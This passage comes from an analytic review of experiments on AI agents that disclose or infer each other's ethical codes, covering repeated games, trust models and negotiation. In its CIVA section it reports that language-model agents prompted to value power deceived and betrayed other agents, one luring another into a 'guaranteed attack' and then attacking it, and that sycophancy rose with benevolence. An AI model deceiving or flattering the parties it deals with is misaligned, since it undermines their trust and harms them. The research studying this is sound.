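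The rule-based agent's result against a defector can't be predicted from its rule alone, because the rule permits retaliation but doesn't require it. If the agent retaliates whenever the rule allows, a selfish partner that looks further ahead has a reason to cooperate, because earning 3 points every round is better than earning 4 points once and 1 point in each round after that.

Disclosure would help some of these pairs and hurt others. Two equality-minded agents that keep defecting against each other could switch to cooperation after a single announcement. A utilitarian agent has nothing to gain by revealing its code to a selfish partner, because only the fear of retaliation might make that partner cooperate, and disclosure would remove that fear.

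Watching a partner play doesn't always reveal its code. In a later version with language models, Tennant lets each agent see only its own last move and its partner's. A utilitarian agent and a kind one then look identical in the Prisoner's Dilemma, since both always cooperate. They would behave differently in a Volunteer's Dilemma where one volunteer is enough. Once its partner has volunteered, the utilitarian agent would stop volunteering, but the kind one would continue, which lowers its own payoff and benefits nobody.

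The follow-up, *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (2024), also uses simple learners but moves from pairs to mixed populations whose members select their partners. Tennant and colleagues found that certain types of moral agents could steer selfish ones towards cooperation. Partner selection may also have contributed. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi had already trained purely selfish agents that could choose their partners, and those agents learned to retaliate against defectors and cooperate with the rest.

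Partner selection can partly replace disclosure, since an agent can leave a partner that defects even if it does not know the reason. But the agent may also leave a partner whose moves only look like defection under the agent's own code, as amTFT's punishments did in the bargaining Coin Game.

### Language models that see only each other's moves

Language models acquire an ethical code in training. Backmann and colleagues tested nine models, all available by May 2025 and since surpassed by newer ones, in repeated games where the moral choice costs money. Each model plays a business owner in monthly rounds. It receives no explicit goal and cannot talk to the other player. After each round it learns both players' moves, and it remembers the last three rounds.

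The games come in three moral settings. In the first, two business partners have signed a contract to report their earnings truthfully. In the second, two AI developers can respect users' privacy or violate it for an advantage. In the third, two makers of a household cleaner can use a safe formula or a cheaper, harmful one. A version without a moral setting serves as the comparison.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma about the cleaner, suppose 88 customers want to buy. If both companies use the safe formula, they get 44 customers each. If only one uses the harmful formula, it gets 66 and the other gets 22. If both use the harmful formula, journalists notice, the market shrinks to 60, and each gets 30. The other game is a public goods game, in which each player decides how much to pay into a shared pot. In the prompts that Backmann and colleagues used, the pot never grows and the players split it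 equally, so each unit paid in returns half a unit to the payer and half to the other player. Since paying in doesn't make the pair richer, the only argument for doing it is moral.

The morality score is the percentage of rounds in which a model cooperates or, in the public goods game, the average share of the required sum that it pays. In the neutral version, scores ranged from 0 for Alibaba's Qwen-3-235B to 34.0 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The moral settings raised every model's score but also widened the range, with Qwen lowest at 7.9 and GPT-4o-mini highest at 76.3. Two of these models would therefore often follow very different codes in the same deal.

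Most of the tests paired a model with a fixed program that always cooperated or always defected. The table below gives four models' scores in games without a risk of bankruptcy. Each cell gives the score against the cooperator, then the score against the defector.

| Model | Contract, Prisoner's Dilemma | Cleaner, Prisoner's Dilemma | Cleaner, public goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.3 / 10.0 | 95.0 / 36.7 | 96.9 / 36.1 |
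| GPT-4o | 100 / 6.7 | 61.7 / 80.0 | 98.9 / 90.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0 / 1.7 | 0.0 / 1.7 | 88.4 / 28.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.3 / 18.3 | 18.3 / 36.7 | 68.3 / 74.2 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet mostly stopped cooperating when its partner defected. GPT-4o also mostly stopped when the partner broke a contract, but it kept using the safe formula when a competitor used the harmful one. One possible explanation is that a partner who cheats forfeits the contract, while customers who have done nothing wrong are still owed a safe product. This is speculative because each score averages only five runs. GPT-4o's score of 61.7, on a scale from 0 to 100, has a standard deviation of 52.6, so the model mostly cooperated in some runs and hardly at all in others.

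Backmann and colleagues also had some of the models play one another, but only in the cleaner setting. In the public goods game, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o had consistently high scores, DeepSeek-R1's were moderate, and Llama's were erratic. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama cooperated little with any partner. DeepSeek-R1 almost always defected there, even against a partner that always cooperated, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet could hardly have improved that behavior by declaring a code.

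Disclosure is more likely to help when companies risk bankruptcy. In some games, a company goes out of business if it gets fewer than 20 customers in a month. With this rule, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score in the privacy version of the Prisoner's Dilemma fell from 100 to 1.7, although its partner always cooperated. A company that respects privacy gets half the market if its partner does the same, which is enough to survive in any month with at least 40 new users. If the partner cheats, the company gets only a quarter, which is too little in any month with fewer than 80. A believable statement that the partner would never cheat might therefore have restored cooperation, but it might have changed nothing if the mention of bankruptcy simply made the model pursue its own gain more.

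### Communities in which some agents hold a value and others do not

Much of what happens in larger groups, such as alliances and attacks on third parties, cannot happen between two agents. In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a small simulated economy called CIVA (Community of Interactive and Value-influenced Agents) and varied how many of its agents held a given value. The standard community has 25 agents, all running on GPT-4o. Each starts with about eight units of resources, uses roughly one a day, and is removed from the population when it has none left.

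Residents earn their living in three factories with a combined capacity of 25 units a day. A factory with capacity *C* and *n* workers produces

R = *C* / (1 + e^(−0.3(*n* − 6)))

and its workers share the output equally. If the residents spread out evenly, the factories run at about 67 per cent of capacity and produce 16.7 units for 25 people, so some of them will starve. If they merged everything into one factory and all worked there, it would produce almost 25 units. They can propose mergers, send messages, give gifts, create new residents, and attack one another. An attack on an equally rich resident succeeds half the time, and the attacker then takes everything the victim has and removes it from the community. A failed attack has no effect. That makes aggression unusually cheap, and the results probably owe something to it.

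The residents get their values from short prompts, each of which emphasises or rejects one of ten values that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz identified across cultures. The main measure is the average population over the whole run, divided by the starting population. When all residents rejected benevolence or security, the population collapsed quickly. Emphasising power or stimulation kept the population down, and rejecting tradition produced a brief boom.

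To study mixed communities, Zhang, Wang and colleagues gave the prompt for benevolence, tradition or power to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of residents and left the rest with GPT-4o's default values. Population sometimes changed abruptly from one level to the next, but the location of these tipping points is uncertain. The main text puts the one for rejecting benevolence at around 25 per cent, while the appendix puts those for benevolence at around 50 per cent. Each level had only three runs, so the evidence for sudden changes is stronger than the evidence for any particular threshold.

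A further analysis measured how fragile the half-and-half communities were by estimating the population at which a healthy community settles and the lower one below which it tends to die out. In the default community, these were 19.0 residents apart. When half the residents rejected benevolence, the gap shrank to 5.4, so a much smaller loss could cause a collapse. When half rejected power, it shrank to 11.2. In one case, residents who rejected power enforced equality so strictly that they had little incentive to expand.

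Most of these collapses look like the result of a bad code rather than of mixing codes. If disagreement itself were the cause, mixed communities should do worse than uniform ones of either kind, and the population should dip somewhere between 0 and 100 per cent adoption. Zhang, Wang and colleagues instead describe largely steady trends in one direction for benevolence and tradition. Rejecting power gave more irregular results, with large fluctuations at around 75 per cent, and might be an exception.

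CIVA also produced deception. GPT-5 counted instances of seven kinds of behavior in the simulation logs, including betrayal and deception, and a manual check of 30 excerpts found no labelling errors. Deception rose with the emphasis on power (a correlation of 0.87) and fell when residents rejected power (−0.97). In one log, a resident who valued power invited another to join a "guaranteed attack" on a third, then attacked the one it had invited. Sycophancy rose with benevolence (0.79).

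These residents could say whatever they liked about their values and intentions, and some lied, so the ability to exchange messages is a poor substitute for disclosure. The lying is less surprising given the prompts. Agents meant to reject benevolence were told to be indifferent to others' needs and focus on their own advantage, which comes close to ordering them to behave badly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such prompts produce temporary tendencies instead of settled values, and that they designed CIVA as a stress test in which survival depends on cooperation.

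### The comparison these experiments leave out

All of these experiments vary the agents' values, partners or circumstances. Testing the effect of disclosure requires keeping those fixed and varying what the agents know about each other's codes. Backmann and colleagues had no condition in which a model learned its partner's code, and CIVA changed the residents' values but not what they knew about one another's values.

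The basic design takes one mixed group and runs it twice in the same games, once without declarations and once with accurate ones. It also needs groups whose members share a code, because a declaration may act as a moral reminder. In the games of Backmann and colleagues, a moral setting alone raised every model's score, and reading a partner's ethical code could have the same effect whatever the code says. If Y is the outcome, the part of the benefit that comes from revealing a difference is

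[Y(mixed, declared) − Y(mixed, silent)] − [Y(same, declared) − Y(same, silent)]

In a hypothetical example, declaring codes raises cooperation from 40 to 65 per cent in mixed pairs and from 60 to 75 per cent in pairs with the same code. Pairs with the same code gain 15 points without any difference to reveal, so revealing a difference would account for the other 10 of the mixed pairs' 25 points.

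Three more conditions would make the result easier to interpret:

- The agents chat freely without any declaration. This separates the effect of the code from the effect of talking at all.
- Each agent receives a declaration that belongs to some other agent in the study. If this helps as much as the true one, the agents are not using what it says.
- Only one agent in each pair declares its code, and each takes a turn. This would reveal whether openness invites exploitation.

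An experimenter who measures only the cooperation rate would count a utilitarian agent's one-sided sacrifices as successes. The experimenter should therefore also score each joint result by both agents' codes and record what each principal receives. It would also help to compare early rounds with late ones. In a repeated game with visible moves, agents can work out much of a partner's code as they play, so a declaration should help most in the early rounds.

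Five runs per condition would be far too few. If results varied as much as GPT-4o's did in the cleaner game, an experimenter would need about 110 runs per condition for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 20-point difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. That many runs would be affordable in simple games. Backmann and colleagues report that GPT-4o cost $0.185 per run, so 110 runs would have cost about $20 for one agent or $40 for a pair.

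## Writing down a code so that another agent can read it and judge by it

An experiment that compares silence with accurate declarations needs ethical codes in a form that another agent can use. The four main formats are a ranking or weighting of values, a list of obligations and prohibitions, a set of ethical principles in order of priority, and a text in ordinary language. The format determines what a partner can work out in advance, and each format omits something that may decide a given case.

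### What a partner can compute from each format

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes its definition of values from Osman and D'Inverno, who call them "human abstract concepts that guide behaviour". To predict a choice, a partner has to get from these concepts to the options. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, do this in two steps. A grounding scores every option by how well it serves each value. Positive weights, which add up to 1, then combine the scores:

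score(option) = *w*₁*A*₁(option) + … + *w*ₘ*A*ₘ(option)

Here *A*ᵢ is the option's alignment with value *i*, and *w*ᵢ is the weight of that value. The agent's value system is the ranking of the options by these totals.

In a constructed example, two robots at the garden door both care about safety and freedom. They share the grounding in the second and third columns but weight the two values differently.

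| Option | Safety | Freedom | Total with safety at 0.6 | Total with safety at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escorted walk | 0.7 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Solitary walk | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Staying in | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

A partner that has both the grounding and the weights can predict the choice among any options it can score, even ones nobody discussed beforehand. A bare ranking is much less useful, because both robots could truthfully declare "safety before freedom" even though one would escort the resident and the other would keep her in. Weights without the grounding can also mislead. If the partner thinks an escort makes the walk only 0.3 safe, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give the walk a score of 0.58, and the partner wrongly predicts that the robot will keep her in.

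Weightings of values can't easily express a flat ban. As long as freedom has some weight, a large enough gain in freedom will outweigh a small enough loss of safety. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents* describes its own model of this kind as fundamentally consequentialist, so a rule-based agent that stated its code this way would only approximate it.

Rankings also leave out most of the values that guide a language model. *Values in the Wild* (2025) found 3,307 values in conversations with Claude and sorted them into 266 clusters, then into 26 larger ones. Ranking just those 26 would mean deciding which comes first in each of 325 pairs. Many of the values are practical or intellectual, such as logical coherence, and few established lists of human values contain anything similar. Priorities also change with the setting. *Ethics and autonomous agents* (Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues, 2017)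 cites psychologists who think values are almost universal but their relative importance depends strongly on context. A care robot might reasonably put privacy above safety in a bedroom and reverse the order on a staircase.

Rules are easier to use, since the door robot can predict its partner from the nurse rule without weights or scores. But a list of rules leaves open which permitted act to choose. Bench-Capon (2019), in *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*, adds that rules can conflict and that nobody can foresee every exception. In Bench-Capon's test case, the ant of the fable, who worked all summer, refuses food to the grasshopper, who played and now faces starvation. The father from the parable of the prodigal son, put in the ant's position, forgives and shares. Both could declare the rule "feed the starving" if the ant had never thought to write down its exception for the idle.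 Lawmakers deal with unforeseen cases by using vague terms such as "reasonable cause", which courts then interpret. A partner that receives a vague rule has to interpret it too.

A partner that reasons in values can still learn something from a list of rules by working out what happens when agents follow them. *Measuring Value Alignment* (2023) treats a norm as a formula that states when an agent may act and what follows. It applies each norm to a model of the world and compares norms by the sequences of states that result. In a constructed example, ten residents ask to go out. Under the nurse rule, six get their walk and nobody falls. Under a rule to escort anyone who asks, all ten go and one falls. The escort rule therefore gives residents more freedom but less safety than the nurse rule.

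Ordered principles resolve some conflicts that a rule list leaves open. Each principle is a test that an action passes or fails, and the order determines which test counts first. A partner that can run the tests can reduce the options to one action or a short list. But the order doesn't set how much of one consideration can be traded for another, so no number of lower-ranked considerations can outweigh a higher one.

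A code written in ordinary language can include exceptions, reasons and examples, and human principals can read it. But agents may interpret it differently, as the three models did when they judged answers by the Model Spec. Ordinary language also doesn't limit what a maker may call a value. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues for frameworks that take a position on how to structure values and norms, partly to keep out arbitrary goals that are neither. Without such a framework, a maker could list "loyalty to our brand" among its robot's values, and a partner would have no formal ground for ignoring it.

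Designers can combine formats, as in the Alignment Card, a machine-readable file that lists an agent's values, limits and escalation rules. On the ward, a sensible combination would be weights and scores for ordinary choices, a few absolute rules, and a text that explains both to the nurses. The declaration should specify which part takes precedence when two of them conflict.

### From values to a rightful action

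*Ethical Judgment of Agents' Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier, 2016) divides an ethical code into separate parts so that agents can use it to judge one another. A theory of the good classifies acts as morally good or bad, while a theory of the right also takes desires and abilities into account to determine what to do. For example, someone may believe that stealing is bad and still find it acceptable for a starving orphan to steal an apple.

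The demonstration is a small program about Robin Hood. At the start, he believes that Paul is poor and that Prince John and Peter are rich, and he wants to court Marian and steal from the rich. The program works out which of the available actions (giving, stealing, taxing, courting and waiting) he desires and which he can perform.

The theory of the good comes next. A value support links a value to an action in a particular context, as when giving to a poor person supports generosity. It works like a grounding, but with a yes or no instead of a score. A moral rule then attaches a verdict to an action or a value in a given situation. Cointe and colleagues give the example "Being honest with a liar is quite good." Robin Hood's rule is that a generous act towards a poor person is moral, so giving to Paul is in his set of moral actions. An agent's set can include actions that it neither wants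 to perform nor is able to perform.

The same notation can represent different ethical theories. General rules about values express a virtue-based code, specific rules about actions express a deontological one, and rules about states and consequences express a consequentialist one.

The theory of the right consists of ethical principles and an order of preference among them. Robin Hood has six principles, and the table gives the results for his three highest-ranked.

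| Action | 1. Possible, moral and desired | 2. Possible, moral and not unwanted | 3. Possible, desired and not immoral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give to Paul | no | yes | no |
| Steal from Prince John | no | no | yes |
| Court Marian | no | no | yes |
| Wait | no | no | no |

No action passes principle 1, and only the gift to Paul passes principle 2, so that gift is Robin Hood's one rightful action. If he reversed just one of the 15 pairs that the six principles form, ranking principle 3 above principle 2, then courting Marian and stealing from Prince John or Peter would all be rightful, but giving to Paul would not.

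Cointe and colleagues also work through an old objection to Kant's ban on lying. A man is hiding in a house, and a would-be murderer asks the owner where he is, threatening to kill the owner too if he does not cooperate. The owner's moral rules are to prevent murders and not to lie. He can tell the truth, lie or refuse to answer. He has three principles:

- Do whatever a moral rule or a desire supports.
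- Avoid whatever a moral rule forbids.
- Follow the doctrine of double effect, which allows an act with a bad side effect if, among other conditions, the reason for it is serious enough.

In Cointe and colleagues' assessment, refusing passes all three tests, telling the truth fails only the second, and lying passes only the first. The owner therefore refuses, whatever order he puts the principles in. But if he could not refuse, he would have to give the man up, again in any order, because telling the truth passes the test that lying passes and one more. Most people would reject that result. It arises because the second test treats lying and helping with a murder as equally forbidden, and because telling the truth passes the third test, which is debatable. A partner that knew only the names and order of these principles could easily predict a lie. A useful declaration therefore has to include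 the tests themselves, or at least their results on some hard cases.

### Three grades of judgment

An agent can run the same process on someone else's behavior. Cointe and colleagues distinguish three grades of judgment by how much the judge knows about the agent it is judging:

- In a blind judgment, the judge knows only what the other agent did. It applies its own beliefs, moral rules and principles.
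- In a partially informed judgment, the judge replaces some of its own material with the other agent's. This may be the other's view of the situation, its theory of the good or its theory of the right.
- In a fully informed judgment, the judge takes over all of the other agent's beliefs, desires, rules and principles, and reruns its reasoning from start to finish.

In the demonstration, Little John gives money to Peter. Robin Hood believes that Peter is rich, and his only rightful action is to give to Paul, so his blind judgment is that Little John is unethical. He would have judged Little John the same way for waiting, because the program classes any action as unethical if Robin Hood would not find it rightful for himself.

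Little John, however, believes that Peter is poor and Paul is rich. When Robin Hood repeats the judgment using these beliefs, he finds Little John ethical. Learning Little John's factual beliefs is enough to reconcile them. Robin Hood has not changed his own moral rule, his principles or their order, and he has learned nothing about Little John's.

Disclosing values alone could have made matters worse. Suppose Little John had sent Robin Hood only his moral rule, which, like Robin Hood's, was to give to the poor. Robin Hood would still have believed that Peter was rich, and might have concluded that Little John was breaking his own rule. An agent that declares a code should therefore also disclose the beliefs it relies on to apply that code. On the ward, these would include each robot's estimate of the resident's risk of falling. But exchanging beliefs does not show which are true, and Robin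 Hood's second verdict would stand however rich Peter was.

Learning the other agent's theory of the good is useful when the agents have different roles. A judge can then assess a doctor's conduct by the code of medical ethics, even if the judge is not bound by it. An agent that instead learns the other's theory of the right can check whether the other's principles and its own lead to the same actions.

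A fully informed judgment tests whether an agent has followed its own code, not whether the judge can accept that code. A thief whose code approves of theft would pass. A robot deciding whether to work with a partner needs to know both, because a partner that follows its own code is predictable but may still do things the robot's code forbids.

The model assumes that the agents share a vocabulary of values and moral verdicts, and Cointe and colleagues do not address how the agents come to share the rest. Their program demonstrates the logic of the three grades in a single story, but it does not test whether agents that judge each other this way cooperate better.

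### Building trust from judgments

A single judgment is a poor basis for deciding whether to cooperate. The 2018 instalment of *Ethics and autonomous agents*, by Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues, extends the model to a series of observed actions. Its cooperation model also appeared in 2020 as *Ethics-Based Cooperation in Multi-agent Systems*. The judge classifies each action as conforming to its own code or not, then calculates

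image = (total weight of conforming actions) / (total weight of all observed actions)

The image is the judge's running opinion of the other agent. In the implementation, an image below 0.4 is "improper", one from 0.4 up to 0.6 is "neutral", and anything higher is "congruent". When the image reaches a threshold, the judge believes it can trust the other agent. The judge can also keep separate images for separate sets of moral rules, so it can trust an agent's honesty but not its care for the environment.

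Trust can then become part of the judge's own code. Boissier and colleagues suggest that responsibility might require an agent to delegate only to partners it trusts, or that an agent might consider it immoral to deceive a partner it trusts to be honest. The way an agent forms its images can also have a moral character. A tolerant judge sets a low threshold until it has seen enough, and a forgiving one gives more weight to recent actions. In a constructed example, a partner breaks the judge's code three times and then conforms twice. If all five actions have equal weight, the partner's image is 2/5 = 0.4, which is neutral. If the weights rise from 1 for the oldest action to 5 for the latest, the image is (4 + 5)/15 = 0.6, which is congruent.

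Boissier and colleagues implemented the model in a simulated asset market. Some agents traded at random, each in either one asset or all of them. Others chose trades by moral rules based on facts about the companies, such as whether a company had an environmental label. Three groups of ethical agents had different theories of the good, and one ethical agent watched and judged the rest.

Agents with the same code kept similar images, as expected, and most others moved slowly towards a value that reflected their behavior. However, some random traders kept an image of exactly 0 or 1 throughout, because the assets they had to trade gave them no chance to do anything the judge considered moral or immoral, respectively. An agent without any ethical code can therefore earn a perfect image if it never has the chance to act immorally, so a few hard choices are better evidence of a partner's code than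 a long record of easy ones.

Boissier and colleagues also acknowledge that an image cannot explain why an agent's behavior looks unethical. The judging agent and the one it judges may differ in their theory of the good, their theory of the right or their view of the situation. Robin Hood could watch Little John give to Peter a hundred times and only become more certain that Little John was a bad man. A declaration can identify the source of the difference.

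The market simulation shows how images develop, but not how useful they are. Boissier and colleagues do not compare the profits, moral record or successful joint projects of agents that use trust with those of agents that don't. They also do not test whether declared codes would produce more accurate images than observation alone.

Another model in the same report shows how precise codes can help a designer. Each agent ranks the teams it could belong to and has its own rule about when to change teams. In one example, agents 1 and 2 form a team and agent 3 is alone, although all three would be happier as a team of three. Agent 1 sees no move it could make by itself that would make it better off. Agent 2 would like to leave, but its rule requires the consent of agent 1, which would be worse off. Agent 3 moves only if it would be better off alone, and it is already alone. So they stay as they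 are, which is miscoordination. A designer who has the rankings and rules can find this failure before the agents meet, whereas a statement in ordinary language that agent 3 was "easily satisfied" would not reveal it. This works at least in small groups, but the computation can become very demanding as groups grow.

### Measuring how far apart two codes are

Cointe and colleagues left measuring the similarity between codes to future work. For two rankings, a natural measure of distance is the share of pairs of values that they order differently. For example, one care robot might rank safety first, then freedom, honesty and privacy, while another swaps safety and freedom but keeps the rest of the order. Four values form six pairs, and the robots disagree only about safety and freedom, so the distance between their rankings is 1/6, or about 17 per cent.

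That figure would be a poor guide to how often the robots clash. At the garden door, every decision is between safety and freedom, so they clash every time. They never clash when the choice is between honesty and privacy, as when a resident asks what the doctor told her neighbour. If 30 of every 100 decisions on the ward were between safety and freedom, the robots would clash in 30 per cent of cases.

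How often a reversed pair of values matters also depends on which values are in it. *On Conforming and Conflicting Values* (2019) starts from Schwartz's observation that actions that pursue one value conflict with some values and agree with others. In its formal model, certain pairs of values always conflict. Reversing such a pair will likely often cause trouble, but reversing two values that usually favour the same action may make no difference for months.

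Weights permit finer comparisons, but a designer then has to decide how to add up the gaps between them. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues describe a method by Lera-Leri and colleagues that uses ℓp-regression to find a consensus among several value systems. The parameter *p* controls how much large gaps count, so the result can range from maximum utility to maximum fairness. Suppose three robots give safety weights of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8. A consensus of 0.6 minimises the total gap, while 0.55 minimises the largest single gap. The designer is then making an ethical choice between keeping the group's total concession low and limiting the largest concession by any one member.

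Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues compare value systems by the choices they produce. Their measure, discordance, is the share of compared pairs of options that two value systems order differently, including pairs where one is indifferent and the other has a preference. Discordance can be calculated from choices alone, so it suits agents whose codes formed in training and who have no list of weights to share. They apply it to data on train travel, where an algorithm learns a shared grounding and sorts people into groups with similar value systems. In a large network of agents, a newcomer could declare its group instead of a full code. But an agent that agrees with its group on 95 per cent of comparisons might disagree on the ones that matter at the garden door.

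Discordance can still miss the disagreements that affect behavior. The next table compares the robot that gives safety a weight of 0.6 with two others, using the same three options at the garden door.

| Safety weights | Gap | Option pairs in dispute | First choices with an escort available | First choices without an escort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 of 3 | Both: escorted walk | Staying in; solitary walk |
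| 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 of 3 | Escorted walk; staying in | Both: staying in |

When an escort is available, the pair of codes whose weights are further apart agree on what to do, and the pair whose weights are closer disagree. Both pairs have the same discordance. When the walking robot is away for repair, the results are reversed.

Designers should therefore compare codes over the options of the task at hand. They can list the situations in which the agents will meet, run both codes on the options in each, and record how often the first choices differ. They should also record how far each agent's score falls, by its own code, if the other agent's choice is followed. With an escort available, the 0.6 robot's score would fall by 0.22 if the resident stayed in, while the 0.8 robot's would fall by only 0.04 if she went for an escorted walk. If both makers accept that the two scores share a common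 scale, this is a reason for the 0.8 robot to give way. Designers would have to repeat the comparison whenever the options changed, even if neither code did.

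## Deciding how much to disclose and when

Once designers know where two codes differ, they have to decide how much of each code the agents should reveal to each other. Revealing everything is rarely the best choice. The door robot needed to know only one of the walking robot's rules. A longer declaration would have taken more work to write and read, and could have given the door robot's maker information that the walking robot's principal wanted to keep private.

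### Four amounts of disclosure

An agent can send its whole ethical code before work starts. Its partner can then work out what the code implies for situations that neither agent's maker foresaw. But a long text gives the partner more to misread, and most of it will have nothing to do with the task.

The agent can instead send only the parts relevant to the task, such as the nurse rule at the garden door, but it is hard to know in advance which parts those will be. A robot might leave out its rules about medicines because the task is a walk, and then the resident needs her inhaler halfway round the garden.

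A yes-or-no answer about compatibility reveals even less. A third party that both makers trust could run the two codes on a list of options and report only whether they choose the same one. For the robots with safety weights of 0.6 and 0.8, the answer would be no when an escort is available and yes when none is. After a "no", the agents know that their codes disagree but not how to resolve the disagreement. Repeated questions can also reveal what the codes contain. If a robot's safety weight is one of 100 possible values, seven well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to find it.

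Finally, an agent can disclose nothing beforehand and give its reasons only when it departs from what its partner expected. This takes little effort, because many tasks will never call for an explanation, but when one is needed it may come too late to prevent harm. Researchers have tested this option more than the others, mostly with simple simulated agents.

### Explaining why a phone rang in a meeting

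*Robust Norm Emergence by Revealing and Reasoning about Context* (Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues, 2018) simulates personal assistants that decide whether to let their owner's phone ring. Societies of 250 or 1,000 agents move between homes, parties, meetings, a library and an emergency room. Each agent has family, friends and coworkers.

One set of norms depends on the place: answer calls at home, at parties and in the emergency room, but ignore them in meetings and the library. Another depends on the caller: always answer family, friends and coworkers, but answer strangers only if the call is urgent. The two sets conflict whenever, for example, a family member rings during a meeting. Ajmeri and colleagues compared three types of agent:

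- Fixed agents follow the listed norms and toss a coin when two of them conflict. They sanction, or express disapproval of, anyone who deviates.
- Sanctioning agents start the same way but learn from other agents' reactions which action pays best. They still judge others by the fixed norms.
- Poros agents also learn, and they reveal the context of their decisions. Neighbours learn who was calling and how urgent the call was, while the caller learns where the phone's owner is and in whose company. Each of them works out what it would have done in that situation and reacts accordingly.

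The table gives the results after learning. Social experience combines the payoffs to the owner, the caller and the neighbours. Cohesion is the share of agents that perceive an action as complying with the norms. Pragmatic agents give everyone's payoff equal weight, considerate agents favour their neighbours, and selfish agents favour themselves.

| Society | Type of agent | Social experience | Cohesion |
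|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Fixed | 0.53 to 0.56 | 52 to 53% |
| Pragmatic | Sanctioning | 1.11 to 1.22 | 61 to 64% |
| Pragmatic | Poros | 2.14 to 2.19 | 82 to 83% |
| Considerate | Sanctioning | −0.33 | 41% |
| Considerate | Poros | −0.14 | 48% |
| Selfish | Sanctioning | 1.22 | 64% |
| Selfish | Poros | 2.13 | 82% |

Revealing context appears to help a lot in two of the three societies, but part of the gain comes from how the model assigns payoffs. Suppose an owner answers an urgent call from a family member in a meeting, with one neighbour present. The owner and the caller each get 1 point. Among sanctioning agents, the neighbour always loses 1 when someone answers in a meeting, so the total is 1. Among Poros agents, a neighbour that would have answered too gains 1, so the total is 3 for the same interruption. People probably do mind an interruption less when they understand it, but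 the size of that effect is an assumption of the model.

The considerate society did badly even with explanations. Its agents gave so much weight to their neighbours that they ignored calls they should have answered, and revealing the context of a bad decision did little to improve it.

All the agents started with the same norms, and they revealed facts about the situation, such as how urgent the call was and where the phone's owner was. This is like Robin Hood learning that Little John believed Peter was poor. The study shows that agents with similar codes can avoid misjudging each other, but it doesn't test what happens when the codes themselves differ. In a follow-up, *Socially Intelligent Genetic Agents for the Emergence of Explicit Norms* (2022), agents explain their violations, and other agents use the explanations to decide on sanctions and identify alternative norms. That study treats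 a violation as a choice between norms, not necessarily as a wrong.

### Choosing reasons that the other agent cares about

*Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2024) simulates 200 agents with different values who decide whether to wear a mask during a pandemic. Half care only about health, and half care only about freedom, which here means acting on their own preference.

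When two agents meet, each acts and gives the other its reason. The recipient adds any new facts in the reason to its own beliefs, and accepts the reason if it would then have acted the same way. An agent can therefore accept a reason without adopting the values behind it.

Tzeng and colleagues compared three societies of agents. In the first, agents share everything they know about their situation. In the second, they share the decision rules they applied. In the third, called Exanna, they also share rules but leave out any private fact that is unrelated to either agent's values. For example, Bella does not wear a mask at the office because there is no risk of infection and masks aggravate her eczema. If her colleague cares about health, Bella can mention the lack of risk and leave out the eczema.

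| Average over ten runs | Share everything | Share rules | Exanna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons accepted | 58% | 58% | 60% |
| Payoff, from −3 to 3 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Private information kept | 0% | almost 0% | 25% |
| Departure from own goal, from 0 to 1 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

Exanna agents did at least as well on every measure while disclosing less, which is good evidence against sharing everything by default. But the gain in accepted reasons was only two percentage points, and Tzeng and colleagues call the effect large because the runs varied so little. Even in the best society, recipients rejected four reasons in ten.

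The higher payoff may come more from agents giving way than from better reasons. Exanna agents met more disapproval at first and then learned to act against their own goals, although they did not depart from those goals significantly more than agents in the society that shared everything. Some norms emerged (were followed by at least 90 per cent of agents) only in the Exanna society, including wearing a mask in a hospital when meeting a colleague who values freedom.

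Agents in all three societies gave reasons, so the experiment compares kinds of reasons but doesn't test whether giving a reason is better than giving none. The agents could also identify each other's values from the start. Exanna depends on this knowledge, because an agent can't choose reasons to suit a partner whose values it doesn't know. In practice, agents would first have to briefly declare their main values, which would let them keep later explanations short and more private.

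### What a partner can do with the information

Disclosure can weaken an agent's bargaining position, for example when a flexible agent meets one that insists on its own code. If the walking robot declares that it will never leave a calling resident unattended, a partner from another maker could ignore every call and rely on the walking robot to go.

The most detailed measurements of this cost concern prices. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) had copies of ten language models trade with each other and varied how much each knew about the others. The prompts told every agent to maximise its own gain. In one setting, a buyer and a seller negotiate the price of a single good. Under partial disclosure, they learn only whether some price would benefit both, while under full disclosure, each learns exactly what the good is worth to the other.

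If the seller's cost is *c*, the buyer's value is *v* and they agree on price *p*, the result scores

4(*v* − *p*)(*p* − *c*) / (*v* − *c*)²

An equal split scores 1 and no agreement scores 0. With a cost of 40 and a value of 80, a price of 60 scores 1 and a price of 75 scores 0.44.

In the second setting, two agents exchange goods, and under partial disclosure each learns how the other ranks the goods. In the third, three buyers and three sellers submit prices at the same time, and partial disclosure reveals the order of the buyers' values and the order of the sellers' costs. The score in both settings is the total gain as a percentage of the maximum.

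| Setting | Model | Partial disclosure | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over a price | GPT-6 Sol | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Bargaining over a price | GPT-5.1 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Bargaining over a price | Grok 4.7 | 0.71 | 0.17 |
| Exchange of goods | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| Exchange of goods | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| Auction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
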